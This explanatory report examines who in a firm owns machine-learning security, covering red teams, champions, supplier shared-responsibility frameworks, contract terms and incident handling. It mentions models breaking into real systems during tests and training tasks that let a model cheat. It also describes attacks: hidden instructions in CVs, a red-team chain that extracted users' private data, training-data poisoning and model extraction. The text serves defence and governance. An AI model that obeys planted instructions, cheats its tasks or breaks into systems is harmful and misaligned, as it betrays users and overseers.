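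An organisation can assign responsibility for AI governance without assigning responsibility for defending its models against attack. IANS notes that governance includes matters such as bias and regulation, which go beyond a security team's usual work. Half of organisations have an AI governance committee, according to IANS, but such a committee could have a clear remit that doesn't include poisoned training data.

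In Heimdal's survey, 56% of British teams that could see all of their organisation's AI use named data leakage as a top concern, compared with 27% of those that could see none of it. Teams with better information seemed to worry more, so a CISO's confidence may reflect poor information rather than safety.

BCG, a consulting firm, comes closer to measuring harm. It found that CISOs whose firms had adopted more security controls were far less likely to report a significant impact from attackers exploiting AI vulnerabilities. But this finding again relies on the CISOs' own reports, and it concerns the controls a firm had, not who was responsible for them.

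To find out whether clear ownership reduces attacks, researchers would need incident records from firms before and after they named an owner, and from similar firms that didn't. They would also have to allow for changes in monitoring, because if a new owner starts logging what people send to the model, the firm will probably record more attacks even if fewer succeed.

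## How firms assign the work internally

A firm can assign responsibility for machine-learning security in several ways, and large firms usually combine them. The table shows the usual form of each arrangement, though details vary from firm to firm.

| Arrangement | Who decides whether a risk is acceptable | Who pays | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The security team takes on ML | CISO, if the firm grants a say over releases | Security budget | Security engineers, who ask the ML team for changes to a model |
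| The ML team secures its own models | Head of the ML team or product owner | Product budget | Data scientists and ML platform engineers |
| AI red team | Product managers, after reading the findings | Central budget for testing, product budget for repairs | Red team finds weaknesses, product team fixes them |
| Security champion | The champion's manager | ML team, in working hours | One member of the ML team, part-time |
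| Cross-functional committee | The members together, or the chair | Each member's department | Whoever the members appoint |
| Lifecycle checks | Whoever can grant an exception, often the security team | Central budget for tools, product budget for compliance | Developers, with specialists for risky products |
| Independent validation | Validators, with a senior risk executive above them | Risk department | Validators test, ML team repairs |

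### The security team or the ML team

A CISO who takes on ML security adds models to the systems the security team already protects. The team is good at catching stolen logins, publicly exposed storage and malicious software libraries. The arrangement fails when the weakness lies in what a model has learned, because the data scientists who would have to retrain it may be busy with an upcoming launch.

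If the ML team secures its own models, the same people can find a suspect batch of data, remove it and retrain. They may also notice a drop in recall before any analyst does. They are less likely to spot a stolen password, and security takes time away from the work their managers judge them on.

In early April 2026, Anthropic put its security team in charge of a company-wide effort to strengthen defences, which took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily moved from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

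The changes included fewer accounts with permanent access to model files or customer data, and computing clusters that block outgoing traffic by default. A single product team could hardly have made them. They also meant that some planned features weren't built that spring, and a security team can't normally require that sacrifice without support from the top of the company.

Anthropic disclosed the effort on 31 August, a month after reporting that its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. Most of the work came before those incidents, and it had missed the area where they happened. Outside firms were running the tests, and someone had accidentally left internet access open.

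### AI red teams

Microsoft officially set up its AI red team in 2018, at first to look for conventional software flaws and evasion attacks on classifiers. The team carried out more than 80 operations on more than 100 products between 2021 and October 2024, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025).

Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and product teams have the resources to fix them, so the red team doesn't have to judge its own repairs. But the product team may decide how soon to make a repair, unless a manager above both teams sets a deadline.

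A red team is well placed to catch attacks that cross several teams' areas. In one operation, the testers learned the names of internal functions by writing instructions in a language for which the model had little training data. They then planted hidden instructions that made the model write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract users' private data. Someone who tested only the model, or only the code around it, could easily have missed the combined attack.

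The team also finds ordinary flaws. A video service that used generative AI relied on an outdated component, through which an attacker could reach the company's internal systems by uploading a doctored video file. The service's developers updated the component and cut it off from the network. A conventional product security team could have found this flaw too.

AI red teams also do work that isn't security. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that their team has increasingly looked for harmful content, and two of their five case studies, on a user in distress and on gender bias in images, involve no attacker, so a CISO who hears that the red team has tested a product should ask what it tested for.

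Google and NVIDIA also have AI red teams. In 2023, NVIDIA described its team as a mixture of offensive security professionals and data scientists. The first of six elements in Google's Secure AI Framework, published the same year, is to extend existing security foundations to AI. Similarly, Google's AI red team worked closely with the company's conventional red teams and added AI specialists.

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, criticise AI red teaming for concentrating on flaws in individual models and neglecting the systems and people around them. They also want firms to record each finding, rank it by risk, fix it and check that the fix hasn't caused a new problem. Without these steps, they write, red teaming is "merely a performative exercise". Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, warned that presenting red teaming as a cure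 for every risk comes close to "security theater".

Microsoft's division of labour could fail in the same way if product teams ignored the findings they received. At least one team acted on them and repaired the video service, but Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report how many findings led to a repair.

### How organisations limit their red teams

For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI or did closely related work. They found the first participants through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, then asked them to suggest others. Ten worked at technology companies, five were university researchers and two worked on government projects. More than half had less than a year's experience. The researchers coded the transcripts by theme and looked for ways organisations shaped the work.

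The study is mainly about harm to users, such as offensive or misleading text. It excluded two people who tested AI systems in textile factories because the risk there was faulty cloth rather than harm to a chatbot's users. The study is therefore indirect evidence about attacks on models, although some interviewees described breaking into systems.

Testing usually came late. Eleven participants said it began after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes came just before release. Fixing a serious problem at that stage is expensive and causes delay. One tester recalled that on the fifth day his boss hinted that the blue team (the defenders) should win, to avoid trouble later.

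Another tester described an attack on weather forecasting software. His team got in through a back door and paused the sensors that supplied the AI. Managers at first thought some of the team's invented disaster reports might be useful for publicity. When the managers understood what the testers could do, they were furious and ordered them to stop. The defenders could not fix the flaw because it was part of the system's basic design.

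Both men worked for outsourcing firms that test other companies' products and depend on those clients for further contracts. Permanent in-house testers may face less pressure to be lenient. But a woman who tested a virtual try-on app inside a technology company also described tension, and said colleagues joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposite sides.

Red teams were often small and junior. One government project set six junior testers against seventeen senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns, who could find flaws as well as anyone but would have had trouble getting senior engineers to fix them.

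Some organisations didn't assign attack and defence to separate people. At one company, the person who simulated attacks also wrote the report and suggested improvements to other departments. This saves a handover, and in a small firm it may be the only option. But testers who work closely with developers may start to think like them. A university researcher told Ren and colleagues that testers who know how a model was trained tend to let that knowledge guide their search for flaws and become less creative.

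The interviews can't show how common these problems are, especially outside China, but they suggest that hiring a red team isn't enough. A firm also has to decide when testing begins, whom the testers report to and who can stop the testing.

### Champions and committees

A security champion is a member of a development team who spends part of the week on security and keeps in touch with the security team. In an ML team, the champion might be a data scientist who has learned about poisoning and evasion attacks, reviews colleagues' plans and knows which security analyst to call. Champions appear to cost little, and they can catch problems early because they are present when the team chooses a dataset or decides to let customers query a model.

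The arrangement fails when the security champion has no time or authority. If the head of the ML team wants to launch, the champion can object but can't stop the launch. The role may also do little for a career. Ren and colleagues cite earlier research finding that AI ethics work often fell to volunteers from marginalised groups and rarely helped them advance. A security champion who gives up a day a week without any reduction in other targets is in much the same position. Champions also change jobs, so the firm should name a deputy.

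A cross-functional committee brings together security, ML, legal, privacy and business staff. It is most useful for questions that one department can't settle, such as whether the recruiting tool may send invitations without a recruiter checking them. It can also catch legal and contractual risks that engineers would miss. Anthropic writes that many goals in its published safety roadmap will need people from many departments to coordinate.

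A task assigned to a committee may not get done, because each member can assume that another department will do it. Committees also tend to meet at fixed intervals, while a developer can change a prompt or connect a new tool in an afternoon.

Deloitte, a consulting firm that sells advice on this subject, recommends that each significant use of AI have a business owner, a technical owner and a risk oversight owner. A firm should also write down who may approve the system, who may pause it, and whom to consult or inform. In Deloitte's view, the CISO should help set the security controls without becoming the default owner of the business outcome. The suggestion is sensible because it lets many people take part while one person remains accountable, but the firm has to state which of the three owners that is.

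### Required checks in the development lifecycle

Microsoft has required its developers to follow a security development lifecycle since 2004. In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced an extension for AI that covers six areas: threat modelling, observability, memory protection, agent identity and permissions, model publishing, and shutdown. Technology Record's *Microsoft’s expanded SDL aims to advance ‘trustworthy AI’ as threats evolve* attributes the announcement to Yonatan Zunger, the company's deputy CISO for AI. His role places AI security under the CISO and gives it a senior person of its own.

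For the recruiting tool, such checks would mean that the developers had to:

- work out how a CV could carry hidden instructions;
- log what the model reads and writes;
- keep one candidate's data out of another's assessment;
- give the tool its own account, without access to payroll;
- record which version of the model went live;
- agree how to switch it off.

The checks catch omissions in any product that goes through the process, including those nobody considers interesting enough for a red team. They also make security work part of the developers' normal schedule, so it is harder to drop when a deadline approaches. Microsoft advises firms to reserve human reviews for their most critical assets and to automate much of the rest.

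A required check may become a formality. One of the experts Ren and colleagues interviewed tested a government chatbot by trying to make it repeat terms from a list of four to five thousand sensitive ones. A system can pass that test and still obey an instruction hidden in a document. Microsoft warns against treating security policy as a checklist, and says its security staff develop requirements with engineers.

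Another weakness is that model updates and new tools arrive faster than traditional reviews can handle, as Microsoft acknowledges. A check before release also won't catch a change that a supplier makes to a rented model six months later, so somebody has to repeat the check after release.

### Independent validation

Banks have long used models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate how much an investment might lose. In 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7, US supervisors asked banks to have models checked for soundness by people who had not built or used them and had no stake in the result. In a bank with a strong validation group, data scientists can't put an important model into service until the validators have examined it.

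A bank's model validators can catch bad assumptions, unsuitable data and exaggerated claims of accuracy. They may miss a backdoor, because standard validation uses realistic data, which is unlikely to contain the backdoor's trigger. The bank has to add attacks to the validators' test plan and hire someone who can carry them out.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, propose going further by bringing in reviewers from outside the team that designs, builds and runs the system. Their method begins with a responsibility matrix that covers everyone from the organisation's leaders to the people the system affects. Reviewers then interview these people, compare the system with a list of good practices and write a report with recommendations. The researchers tried the method on a tool that tags business documents at a large private company and on one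 that helps a government agency allocate housing assistance.

Outsiders have less reason to please the head of the product, but they may not get all the data they need. Advice is also easier to follow before the system is finished. Kim and colleagues report early signs that the method is usable and finds problems specific to each system. Their evidence is those two trials, which they ran themselves, and six interviews with experts. The method covers AI systems in general, so a firm worried about attackers would have to add its own questions about attacks.

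### Who should have the last word

The people who build a model have a conflict of interest, because reporting a serious flaw delays their own launch. Their managers have the same reason to hope that a flaw isn't serious. A central team has less to lose from bad news, but it still works for the same executives, and managers stopped even the outside testers of the weather software. To be independent, testers therefore need a senior person who will back them when acting on their findings would be expensive.

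A central team can also refuse a release if the firm gives it that power. But a CISO who is blamed for attacks and not for late products has a strong incentive to refuse too often. Colleagues who expect a refusal may stop asking. A recruiter, for example, might install an AI agent without seeking approval.

A central team can also look across all of the firm's systems and notice, for example, that five products depend on the same unprotected store of models. It can do this only for systems it knows about and thinks to include. Anthropic's security team had a wide view and strong backing, but its effort missed the tests that outside firms were running.

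Supporters of making the ML team responsible for security argue that data scientists know what normal data looks like and how much a defence would reduce a model's accuracy. This knowledge is hard to replace. But data scientists may know little about attackers, and familiarity with a model can lead them to search too narrowly for its flaws.

Local owners also have the access they need to make a repair the same day. Anthropic's training tasks are a useful test of this argument. Its models train on reinforcement learning environments, which are automatically scored tasks, and each environment has an owner. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than its central reviewers could check them, which is the delay that supporters of local ownership warn about. In April it paused changes to the environments for about a month and asked the owners to test and repair them.

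During the freeze, the company flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks or ways for a model to cheat. These were defects rather than attacks, but the same people would handle any poisoned tasks. Local owners had evidently let many problems through, and some human reviewers in the central check dismissed valid warnings from the automatic monitors as false alarms.

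Firms have reason to give the security work to the ML team, which has the knowledge and access to do it quickly, and to let someone with more independence and a wider view decide whether the work is good enough. A large firm can therefore have the ML team build and maintain the defences and give someone outside the team the power to stop a release. A start-up with four engineers can't separate these roles, but it can ask one of them to review a model that the others built.

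### Owners for the gaps between components

Even a firm that has named an owner for every model and server may have gaps between those owners' responsibilities. Iyer (2026), in *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams*, compares conventional software teams, mixed teams, and "AI-native" teams, whose systems mainly produce model output and act without approval at each step. Iyer's framework describes a team by who owns what, how the team verifies its work, what triggers an alarm, who may intervene and what the team can observe.

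Iyer then scores how well each type of team could handle a given failure. A team gets 0, 1 or 2 points each for detecting the failure, containing it, and escalating it to somebody accountable. A total of 2 or less out of 6 counts as low.

In Iyer's worked example, a team updates its model so that the average output stays the same but individual outputs vary more. Another department's software starts to fail occasionally because it treats every output as certain. No alarm covers this, so detection (d) is 0. The first team can restore the old model once someone has found the cause, so c = 1. Neither department owns the connection between them, so escalation (s) is 0 and the total is 1. If the other department's software were built to expect variation, detection and escalation would each rise to 1 and the total to 3.

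Conventional and mixed teams had no low scores, while AI-native teams had five. All five disappeared when Iyer assigned owners to the AI-native team for the agreed behaviour of each tool, the sequence of an agent's actions, and the boundary with other departments.

This result is nearly circular, because Iyer had defined AI-native teams as lacking those owners. Iyer acknowledges this, stating that the scores come from a model of teams and not from observing real ones. Three senior engineering managers recognised most of the framework from their own experience, giving a positive rating in 90 of 94 cases. That suggests the gaps are plausible but doesn't show how many teams have them.

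The practical part of the paper is a list of suggested owners, which a manager can use without accepting the scores.

| What needs an owner | Suggested owner | Warning sign | Power the owner needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool's agreed behaviour | One person for each tool or collection of tools | The tool does something other than what its description promises | Disable the tool or fix its version |
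| An agent's sequence of actions | Owner of the agent or workflow | An action outside the agent's task | Stop the run |
| The boundary between departments | One owner, named jointly by both sides | Outputs vary more than usual | Correct records on both sides |
| The model version | Model owner | Output quality drifts | Restore an earlier version |
| Changes nobody announced | One person for all such changes | A supplier, prompt or tool has changed | Halt further use |

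Iyer also cites Air Canada, a company outside the technology industry, whose chatbot invented a refund policy. The airline tried to avoid responsibility by arguing that the bot was "a separate legal entity", but a Canadian tribunal held it liable in 2024. No attacker was involved, but an airline whose chatbot had obeyed an attacker's hidden instruction would be unwise to rely on the same argument.

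### Evidence that an arrangement reduces attacks

Microsoft calls its lifecycle "proven" but gives no attack figures to support this, and its announcement of the AI extension includes no results. Bullwinkel and colleagues count operations and products, which measures the red team's workload. Their account of the video service is better evidence because the developers closed a specific route into the company, but it can't show how many other routes remain. Even a count of findings would be hard to interpret, since it could rise because testers improved or because products got worse.

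Anthropic lists the defences it added and says that most teams met their criteria, but it doesn't state the criteria or compare attacks before and after. Kim and colleagues write that their framework doesn't try to show that a good process causes good outcomes. Ren and colleagues studied how organisations weaken testing, so their interviews don't measure what stronger testing would achieve.

The arrangements may work, but this evidence doesn't include a measured reduction in attacks that a firm could base its choice on. Their popularity doesn't show that they work either, since large technology companies might run AI red teams because the teams prevent attacks or because customers have come to expect them.

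A firm can collect some evidence of its own. Deloitte suggests rehearsing events such as a compromised model or a prompt injection, and recording how many agents have an owner and how long it takes to revoke an agent's access. The security team could also put a harmless batch of altered records into a test copy of the training data and time how long the right person takes to hear of it. Speed is only part of the arrangement's value, but the firm could repeat the test after a reorganisation and compare the results.

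### A responsibility matrix for a bank's fraud model

The following matrix is for a hypothetical bank with a model that scores card payments for fraud. Online shops can request a score through a programming interface before they accept a payment. The head of fraud runs the department that uses the model.

| Threat | Task | Does the work | Answers for it | Consulted | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
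| Poisoned training data | Trace where new records came from and hold back doubtful ones | Data engineers | Head of data science | Fraud investigators, security team | Validators |
| Poisoned training data | Compare each retrained model with the previous one | Validators | Head of model risk | Data scientists | Head of fraud |
| Model extraction | Limit the number of queries and the detail of the answers | ML platform engineers | Head of fraud | Security team, data scientists | Staff who deal with the shops |
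| Model extraction | Look for shops that may be copying the model | Security monitoring | CISO | Data scientists | Head of fraud |
| Evasion | Train and test the model on disguised fraud | Data scientists | Head of data science | Fraud investigators, AI red team | Validators |
| Evasion | Set the score at which a person must check a payment | Fraud analysts | Head of fraud | Data scientists, customer service | Security team |
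| All three | Decide whether the model goes live with the remaining risk | Head of fraud | Head of fraud | CISO, validators | Board risk committee |

To poison the data, criminals could open accounts and make hundreds of small payments that share an unusual combination of amount and type of shop. Nobody disputes these payments, so the bank labels them as legitimate and trains on them. Later the criminals use the same combination for fraud. Holding back doubtful records would make the data engineers' figures worse. The head of data science is responsible for this task because she can refuse to train on the batch and can tell the engineers that she prefers an incomplete delivery to a doubtful one.

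The validators have a second chance to catch the problem when they run the old and new models on the same month's payments and examine those that only the new model approves. This comparison will probably miss the problem if the criminals haven't used their combination that month, so the bank still needs the first check.

Suppose an attacker trying to extract the model needs 100,000 scores to make a useful copy, and the bank limits each shop to 3,000 queries a day. The attacker would need 34 days with one shop but only four with ten, and each shop would look like a normal customer. The limit therefore does little unless the monitoring team can link the ten accounts, using the platform engineers' query logs and a data scientist's help. The head of fraud sets the limit because a strict one could block an honest shop in the week before Christmas.

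Responding to evasion involves a staffing decision. If the bank handles a million payments a month and sends 0.5% of them to a person, investigators have 5,000 cases to review. At six minutes each, the cases take 500 hours, which requires four investigators who each have 125 hours a month for casework. Lowering the threshold to send 1% would catch more disguised fraud but require eight investigators. A data scientist can estimate how much fraud each threshold would catch, but hiring four more investigators is up to the head of fraud, who also answers to customers whose payments are waiting.

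Whoever sets the threshold is also responsible for the boundary between departments that concerns Iyer. The model may give a payment a score of 0.73, but the software that blocks payments needs a yes or a no. The threshold turns the score into that decision, so the person who sets it should be told when the data scientists change the model.

Four people answer for individual tasks in this matrix, and the head of fraud answers for the result as a whole. He also has the strongest interest in an early launch, so the validators need the power to block it. If they and the head of fraud disagree, the bank's chief risk officer decides. The bank should put this rule in writing before the first dispute, while nobody knows whose launch it will delay.

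## How duties are divided between a firm and its suppliers

The bank in that example trains its own fraud model, so it can give every task to its own staff. A firm that rents a model has to leave part of the work to the supplier. Cloud companies describe this division in a shared responsibility model, which states which security duties belong to the supplier and which to the customer.

### From cloud computing to AI

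A firm that keeps its computers in its own building has to protect everything from the machines to the data. According to Microsoft's *Shared responsibility in the cloud*, some of these duties pass to the supplier when the firm moves to the cloud. The number depends on what the firm rents. With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the firm rents machines and installs its own software. With platform as a service (PaaS), the supplier also runs the tools on which the firm builds its applications. With software as a service (SaaS), the firm buys a finished application and mostly decides who may use it and what data goes in. In *Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) calls its own duties security "of" the cloud and the customer's duties security "in" the cloud.

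Dividing duties between a firm and its suppliers works well when each party can repair the part it controls. For example, a supplier can patch a flaw in its database program, while the firm can rewrite a website that passes visitors' commands to the database.

In general, whoever performs a task is responsible for securing it. Microsoft divides AI systems into three layers. The platform layer runs the model and needs a safety system that filters harmful inputs and outputs. The application layer connects the model to users and data, and needs its own checks on plugins and on what goes into the prompt. The usage layer covers the people who use the system, and needs access controls, training and rules on acceptable use.

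AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts systems by how much of the model and its data the customer owns. Its five scopes are a consumer application, an application bought under a business contract, an application built on someone else's model, a model the customer has fine-tuned (trained further on its own data), and a model the customer trained from scratch.

In May, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards body OASIS, published a third version, the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026). It has five layers, adding one for information and another for the model's developer, which may not be the company that runs the platform. It also extends the usage layer to cover the rules of the customer's industry.

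| Publisher | Customer's part: finished service | Customer's part: application on a hosted model | Customer's part: model the firm runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Usage and data | Application, usage and data | Model, application, usage and data |
| AWS | Data, roles and permissions | Application and data | Depends on who trained the model; everything if the firm did |
| CoSAI | A share of every layer except the model developer's | Business and usage; a share of information, application and platform; evaluating the model | All five layers |

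CoSAI wants exactly one accountable party for each component, but its summary table labels the application both "customer-owned" and "provider-managed" when a firm runs its own model on rented machines. The appendix clarifies that the provider manages only the underlying infrastructure.

Microsoft advises firms to start with finished services such as its own Copilot, and to build models only if they have deep expertise. Microsoft gains if they follow this advice. The advice is still reasonable for a firm without specialists, although the firm gives up control along with the duties.

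### A doctored CV in three kinds of system

Suppose the employer with the recruiting tool receives a CV containing a hidden instruction to approve the candidate. The tool could be an assistant bought as a finished service, an application the employer's developers built on a hosted model, or a model the employer runs itself.

| Who can… | Finished assistant | Application on a hosted model | Model the firm runs |
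|---|---|---|---|
| Filter the CV | Supplier; employer only before upload | Supplier and employer | Employer |
| Restrict what the model can do | Employer, within the supplier's settings | Employer | Employer |
| See the logs | Supplier; employer's administrators if the plan allows it | Employer for the application, supplier for the model service | Employer, if it has set them up |
| Change the model | Supplier | Supplier; employer can switch models and sometimes fine-tune | Employer, if it has the skill |

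An employer that uses the finished assistant depends on filters it can't adjust. AWS's *Securing generative AI* advises such customers to study the supplier's controls and ask for independent audit reports. The employer can also screen files before anyone uploads them, but the usual screening software looks for confidential data leaving the organisation and would probably pass a CV with an extra sentence. The employer's access to logs depends on which product it has bought. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) mention access to content and usage logs for administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise, but not for those of ChatGPT Business.

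A firm that uses a hosted model can add its own filter, such as the one AWS sells with Bedrock, its service for renting models. It usually can't change the filters the model's developer has built in. The firm can also decide what the application can access, which matters more because AWS tells customers to assume that prompt injection can succeed. In AWS's example, a customer tells a shop's chatbot to pretend that he is somebody else and asks for that person's orders. The attempt fails if the chatbot passes the customer's real identity to the order system, which then releases only his own orders.

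That defence is less useful against the CV. The candidate never logs in, so the tool acts for the recruiter, who is allowed to invite anybody. The employer would have to give the tool fewer rights than the recruiter has, for example by letting it draft invitations but not send them.

A firm that runs its own model can log everything and retrain the model to ignore instructions in CVs. It also has to check that the model file comes from a trusted source and that nobody has altered it. But no supplier is filtering anything for the firm, and if it downloaded the model, it probably doesn't have the original training data. It could train the model further or replace it, but it would struggle to find poisoned examples from the original training.

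CoSAI's appendix assigns responsibility by type of prompt. In a finished service, the customer is accountable for what a user enters, and the application's developer is accountable for documents the system retrieves. The employer is therefore accountable for the hidden line if the recruiter attaches the CV, but the developer is accountable if the assistant fetches the same CV from a mailbox. For documents retrieved on a hosted platform, CoSAI lists accountability as "shared", which its rule of one accountable party was meant to prevent.

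### Who is accountable for prompt injection

CoSAI also works through an attack in which prompt injection makes a customer-service chatbot reveal personal data:

- The model's developer is accountable for the model's susceptibility and for documenting known weaknesses.
- The cloud platform is accountable for keeping its customers' systems apart.
- The application's developer is accountable for the checks that should have kept the chatbot away from the data.
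- The firm that deployed the chatbot is accountable for classifying the data and deciding what the chatbot could reach.

In *Prompt injection security*, AWS accepts responsibility for protecting Bedrock itself but states that responsibility for preventing prompt injection "lies with the customer", even though its own guide tells customers to expect such attacks. AWS compares this to customers' duty to prevent SQL injection in programs that use an AWS database, and recommends parameterised queries and the removal of special characters. The comparison is poor, because language models have no equivalent of parameterised queries, and a plain English sentence in a CV contains no special characters to remove.

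An employer that screens CVs with a supplier's model needs information from both sides to estimate the risk, because the supplier can't see what the employer has connected to the model and the employer can't retrain it. If the employer received 2,000 CVs a month, 1% contained a hidden instruction, and one instruction in ten worked, the tool would wrongly approve two candidates a month. Only the employer can count the CVs, but the supplier is better placed to measure how often the instructions work. CoSAI suggests that customers ask a model's developer for its red-team results, which could provide that success rate, though real attackers may succeed more often than the testers did.

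### What supplier contracts promise

CoSAI leaves the consequences of a failure to be decided by regulation, internal policy and contracts. Some firms surveyed in 2020 expected suppliers to provide the security, but current standard contract terms don't support that expectation.

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers receive the service "as is", without a warranty that it will be error-free. The customer is responsible for all activity under its account and for deciding where a person should review the model's output. The terms generally limit each side's liability to the fees paid over the previous 12 months and exclude lost profits, business and data. A customer paying £500 a month could recover at most £6,000.

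Anthropic will defend customers against claims that the service infringes intellectual property. Customers must defend Anthropic against third-party claims related to data they supply, and the limit on liability doesn't apply to that duty. A doctored CV is data the employer supplied, so on a plain reading the employer might have to pay if a rejected candidate sued Anthropic over the tool's decision. An arbitrator could see it differently, and the law may impose duties that a contract can't remove.

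Suppliers make some promises about security. Anthropic promises to protect customers' content with reasonable care and not to train on it. OpenAI promises to follow its own published security measures. These promises are about keeping customers' data safe, and a supplier could keep all of them while its model obeyed instructions in a CV. The customer also has no right to a better model. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that monitors such documents, reports that OpenAI's business terms don't guarantee that the company will correct defects.

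Suppliers have a fair reason not to guarantee resistance to prompt injection. Nobody knows how to stop it completely, and a supplier that gave the guarantee would take on the risk of whatever each customer chose to connect. Anthropic allows signed amendments, so a large bank may be able to negotiate better terms, but an employer that signs up online probably can't.

### Users who can't judge the risk

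The technology news site SiliconANGLE argues that agents need a new way to divide responsibility, because authority over what they do is spread across a chain of models, platforms, partners and customers. CoSAI proposes shifting accountability as agents become more independent. The user is mainly accountable when a person starts every action. When the agent carries out plans that a person only approves or monitors, accountability shifts to the application's developer. When the agent acts alone within its field, the developer shares accountability with the agent platform's supplier, though the customer still sets the limits.

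Under OpenAI's terms, the customer is responsible for whatever its agents do and for providing oversight suited to the task. Customers also use outside apps at their own risk, and OpenAI warns them not to enable an app unless they trust it and have read its terms.

Such oversight depends on how well the person providing it understands the risks. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers often leave security to the language model, through vague instructions, or to users who can't fully assess the risks. The researchers, who work at IBM, tested two commercial agent products in 2025 and afterwards asked the development teams what protection they had relied on. One team, which had built an assistant for fixing software, said anyone who assigned the assistant a task was consenting to everything it then did. But an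 attacker could hide instructions in the task, so users could be consenting to something they hadn't seen. The makers of the second product, a platform for building agents, had imposed few restrictions because they assumed users would add safeguards later.

Two products are too few to show how common this is, but the argument is still convincing because the recruiter is in the same position. She may click "approve" on a shortlist while unable to see the white text that produced it. Eykholt and colleagues want researchers to supply ready-made protection, such as sealed environments in which an agent can run code, so that developers don't have to become security experts. That would limit the damage an agent can do to other systems, but it wouldn't help the recruiter tell a good candidate from a dishonest one.

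The approval requirement is also easy to remove. In AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, an agent that proposes meeting times and waits for approval is in the second of four scopes, and one that sends the invitations itself is in the third. If the product owner lets the first agent send invitations without approval, it moves to the third scope, where AWS expects continuous monitoring and a way to shut the agent off. Somebody has to build that monitoring, even though the product owner may see the change as one setting.

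### Who reads the terms

Lawyers check a contract for liability and privacy, and purchasing staff check the price. Either group may notice that the contract requires the customer to decide where human review is needed, but they would not normally tell the engineer who designs the approval screen. CoSAI suggests a committee on which compliance or legal staff lead the business layer and vendor managers lead the layer covering the model's developer. Vendor managers are well placed to demand a red-team report, though they will need a security engineer to judge it.

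In some firms, the lawyers have not read the supplier's terms. Anthropic's terms take effect when the customer accepts them online or first uses the service, so a developer with a company card could agree to them before a lawyer sees them. If a recruiter uses a personal account for work, the employer has no contract with the supplier.

The employer can go through both suppliers' terms clause by clause and name an owner for each duty the terms leave to the employer. The clauses below come from those terms, and the owners are suggestions for the recruiting tool.

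| Term | What the employer has to do | Possible owner |
|---|---|---|
| Customer decides where human review is appropriate (Anthropic) | Choose which of the tool's decisions a recruiter checks | Product owner |
| Customer answers for all activity under its account (Anthropic) | Protect the access keys and look for unusual use | Security monitoring |
| No warranty that the service is free of errors (Anthropic) | Test the tool with doctored CVs, and again after each change of model | Product security |
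| Customer sets limits for agents and reviews their actions (OpenAI) | Restrict the tool's access and keep its logs | ML platform engineer |
| Customer uses outside apps at its own risk (OpenAI) | Approve each app before staff can enable it | CISO |
| Supplier can change the terms on 30 days' notice (Anthropic) | Read each new version and tell the other owners | Legal department |

The last duty is the easiest to miss because Anthropic can give notice by posting the new terms. The 30 days may therefore pass without the employer receiving an email.

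## Who acts when a system is attacked

An employer and its suppliers can agree in writing who does what, but during an attack their staff may have only hours to carry this out. Security teams usually handle an incident in six steps. They notice it, decide how serious it is and who should deal with it (triage), contain it, investigate it, repair the weakness and notify the people affected. The steps overlap, and an investigator may find something that requires further containment. All six apply to ML systems, but at each one the security team lacks something it has for ordinary software.

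### Noticing an attack

On an ordinary server, the security team can write rules that raise an alarm when, for example, one account logs in from two countries within an hour. For a model, the useful records are its inputs, its outputs and, if it is an agent, the tools it used. ML platform engineers usually hold these records if anyone does, and practitioners told interviewers that they rarely monitored the records for attacks. Alarm rules are also harder to write for a model because, for example, a line in a CV that orders the reader to approve the candidate looks much like one that politely asks for an interview.

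*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on reporting attacks on agents that draws on 23 experts from universities and industry, still lists automatic detection as an open research question. For now, the first sign may come from a person, such as a recruiter who interviews a clearly unsuitable candidate to whom the screening tool gave a top score. She will probably call the IT help desk, where her report will sound like a complaint about a bad product. The firm can tell the help desk to save the CV and the tool's output in such cases and send both to product security.

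### Confirming a report

An analyst who receives a report normally repeats the attack to see whether it works. A flaw in ordinary software usually behaves the same way each time, but a language model may answer the same question differently. In the first year of its AI bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, Google received more than 140 reports about its generative AI products. About one in six led a product team to change something, a rate close to that for its other products, according to Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. Sometimes staff couldn't reproduce the behaviour even from a clear report with a video, and couldn't tell whether they were doing something wrong, the report was mistaken, or the behaviour occurred about once in a hundred attempts.

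If an attack works with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that it works at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 0.01, an analyst who tries ten times has about a 10% chance of reproducing the attack, and needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance. The analyst therefore needs a program that repeats the input. The analyst also needs someone on the ML team who knows which version of the model was running on the day of the attack.

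### Which team receives the report

Microsoft has adapted its triage rules to AI. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote an AI supplement to the company's "bug bar", the list it uses to rank conventional flaws. Microsoft then announced a public classification in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023), so that outside researchers and its own engineers could discuss reports in the same terms.

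Google started a separate bug bounty for AI in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* describes what it covers. The table compares the program with Microsoft's classification as of late 2024.

| What the attacker achieves | Microsoft's severity rating | Google's bug bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Takes another user's data | Critical if the victim doesn't have to click anything, otherwise Important | Pays up to $15,000 |
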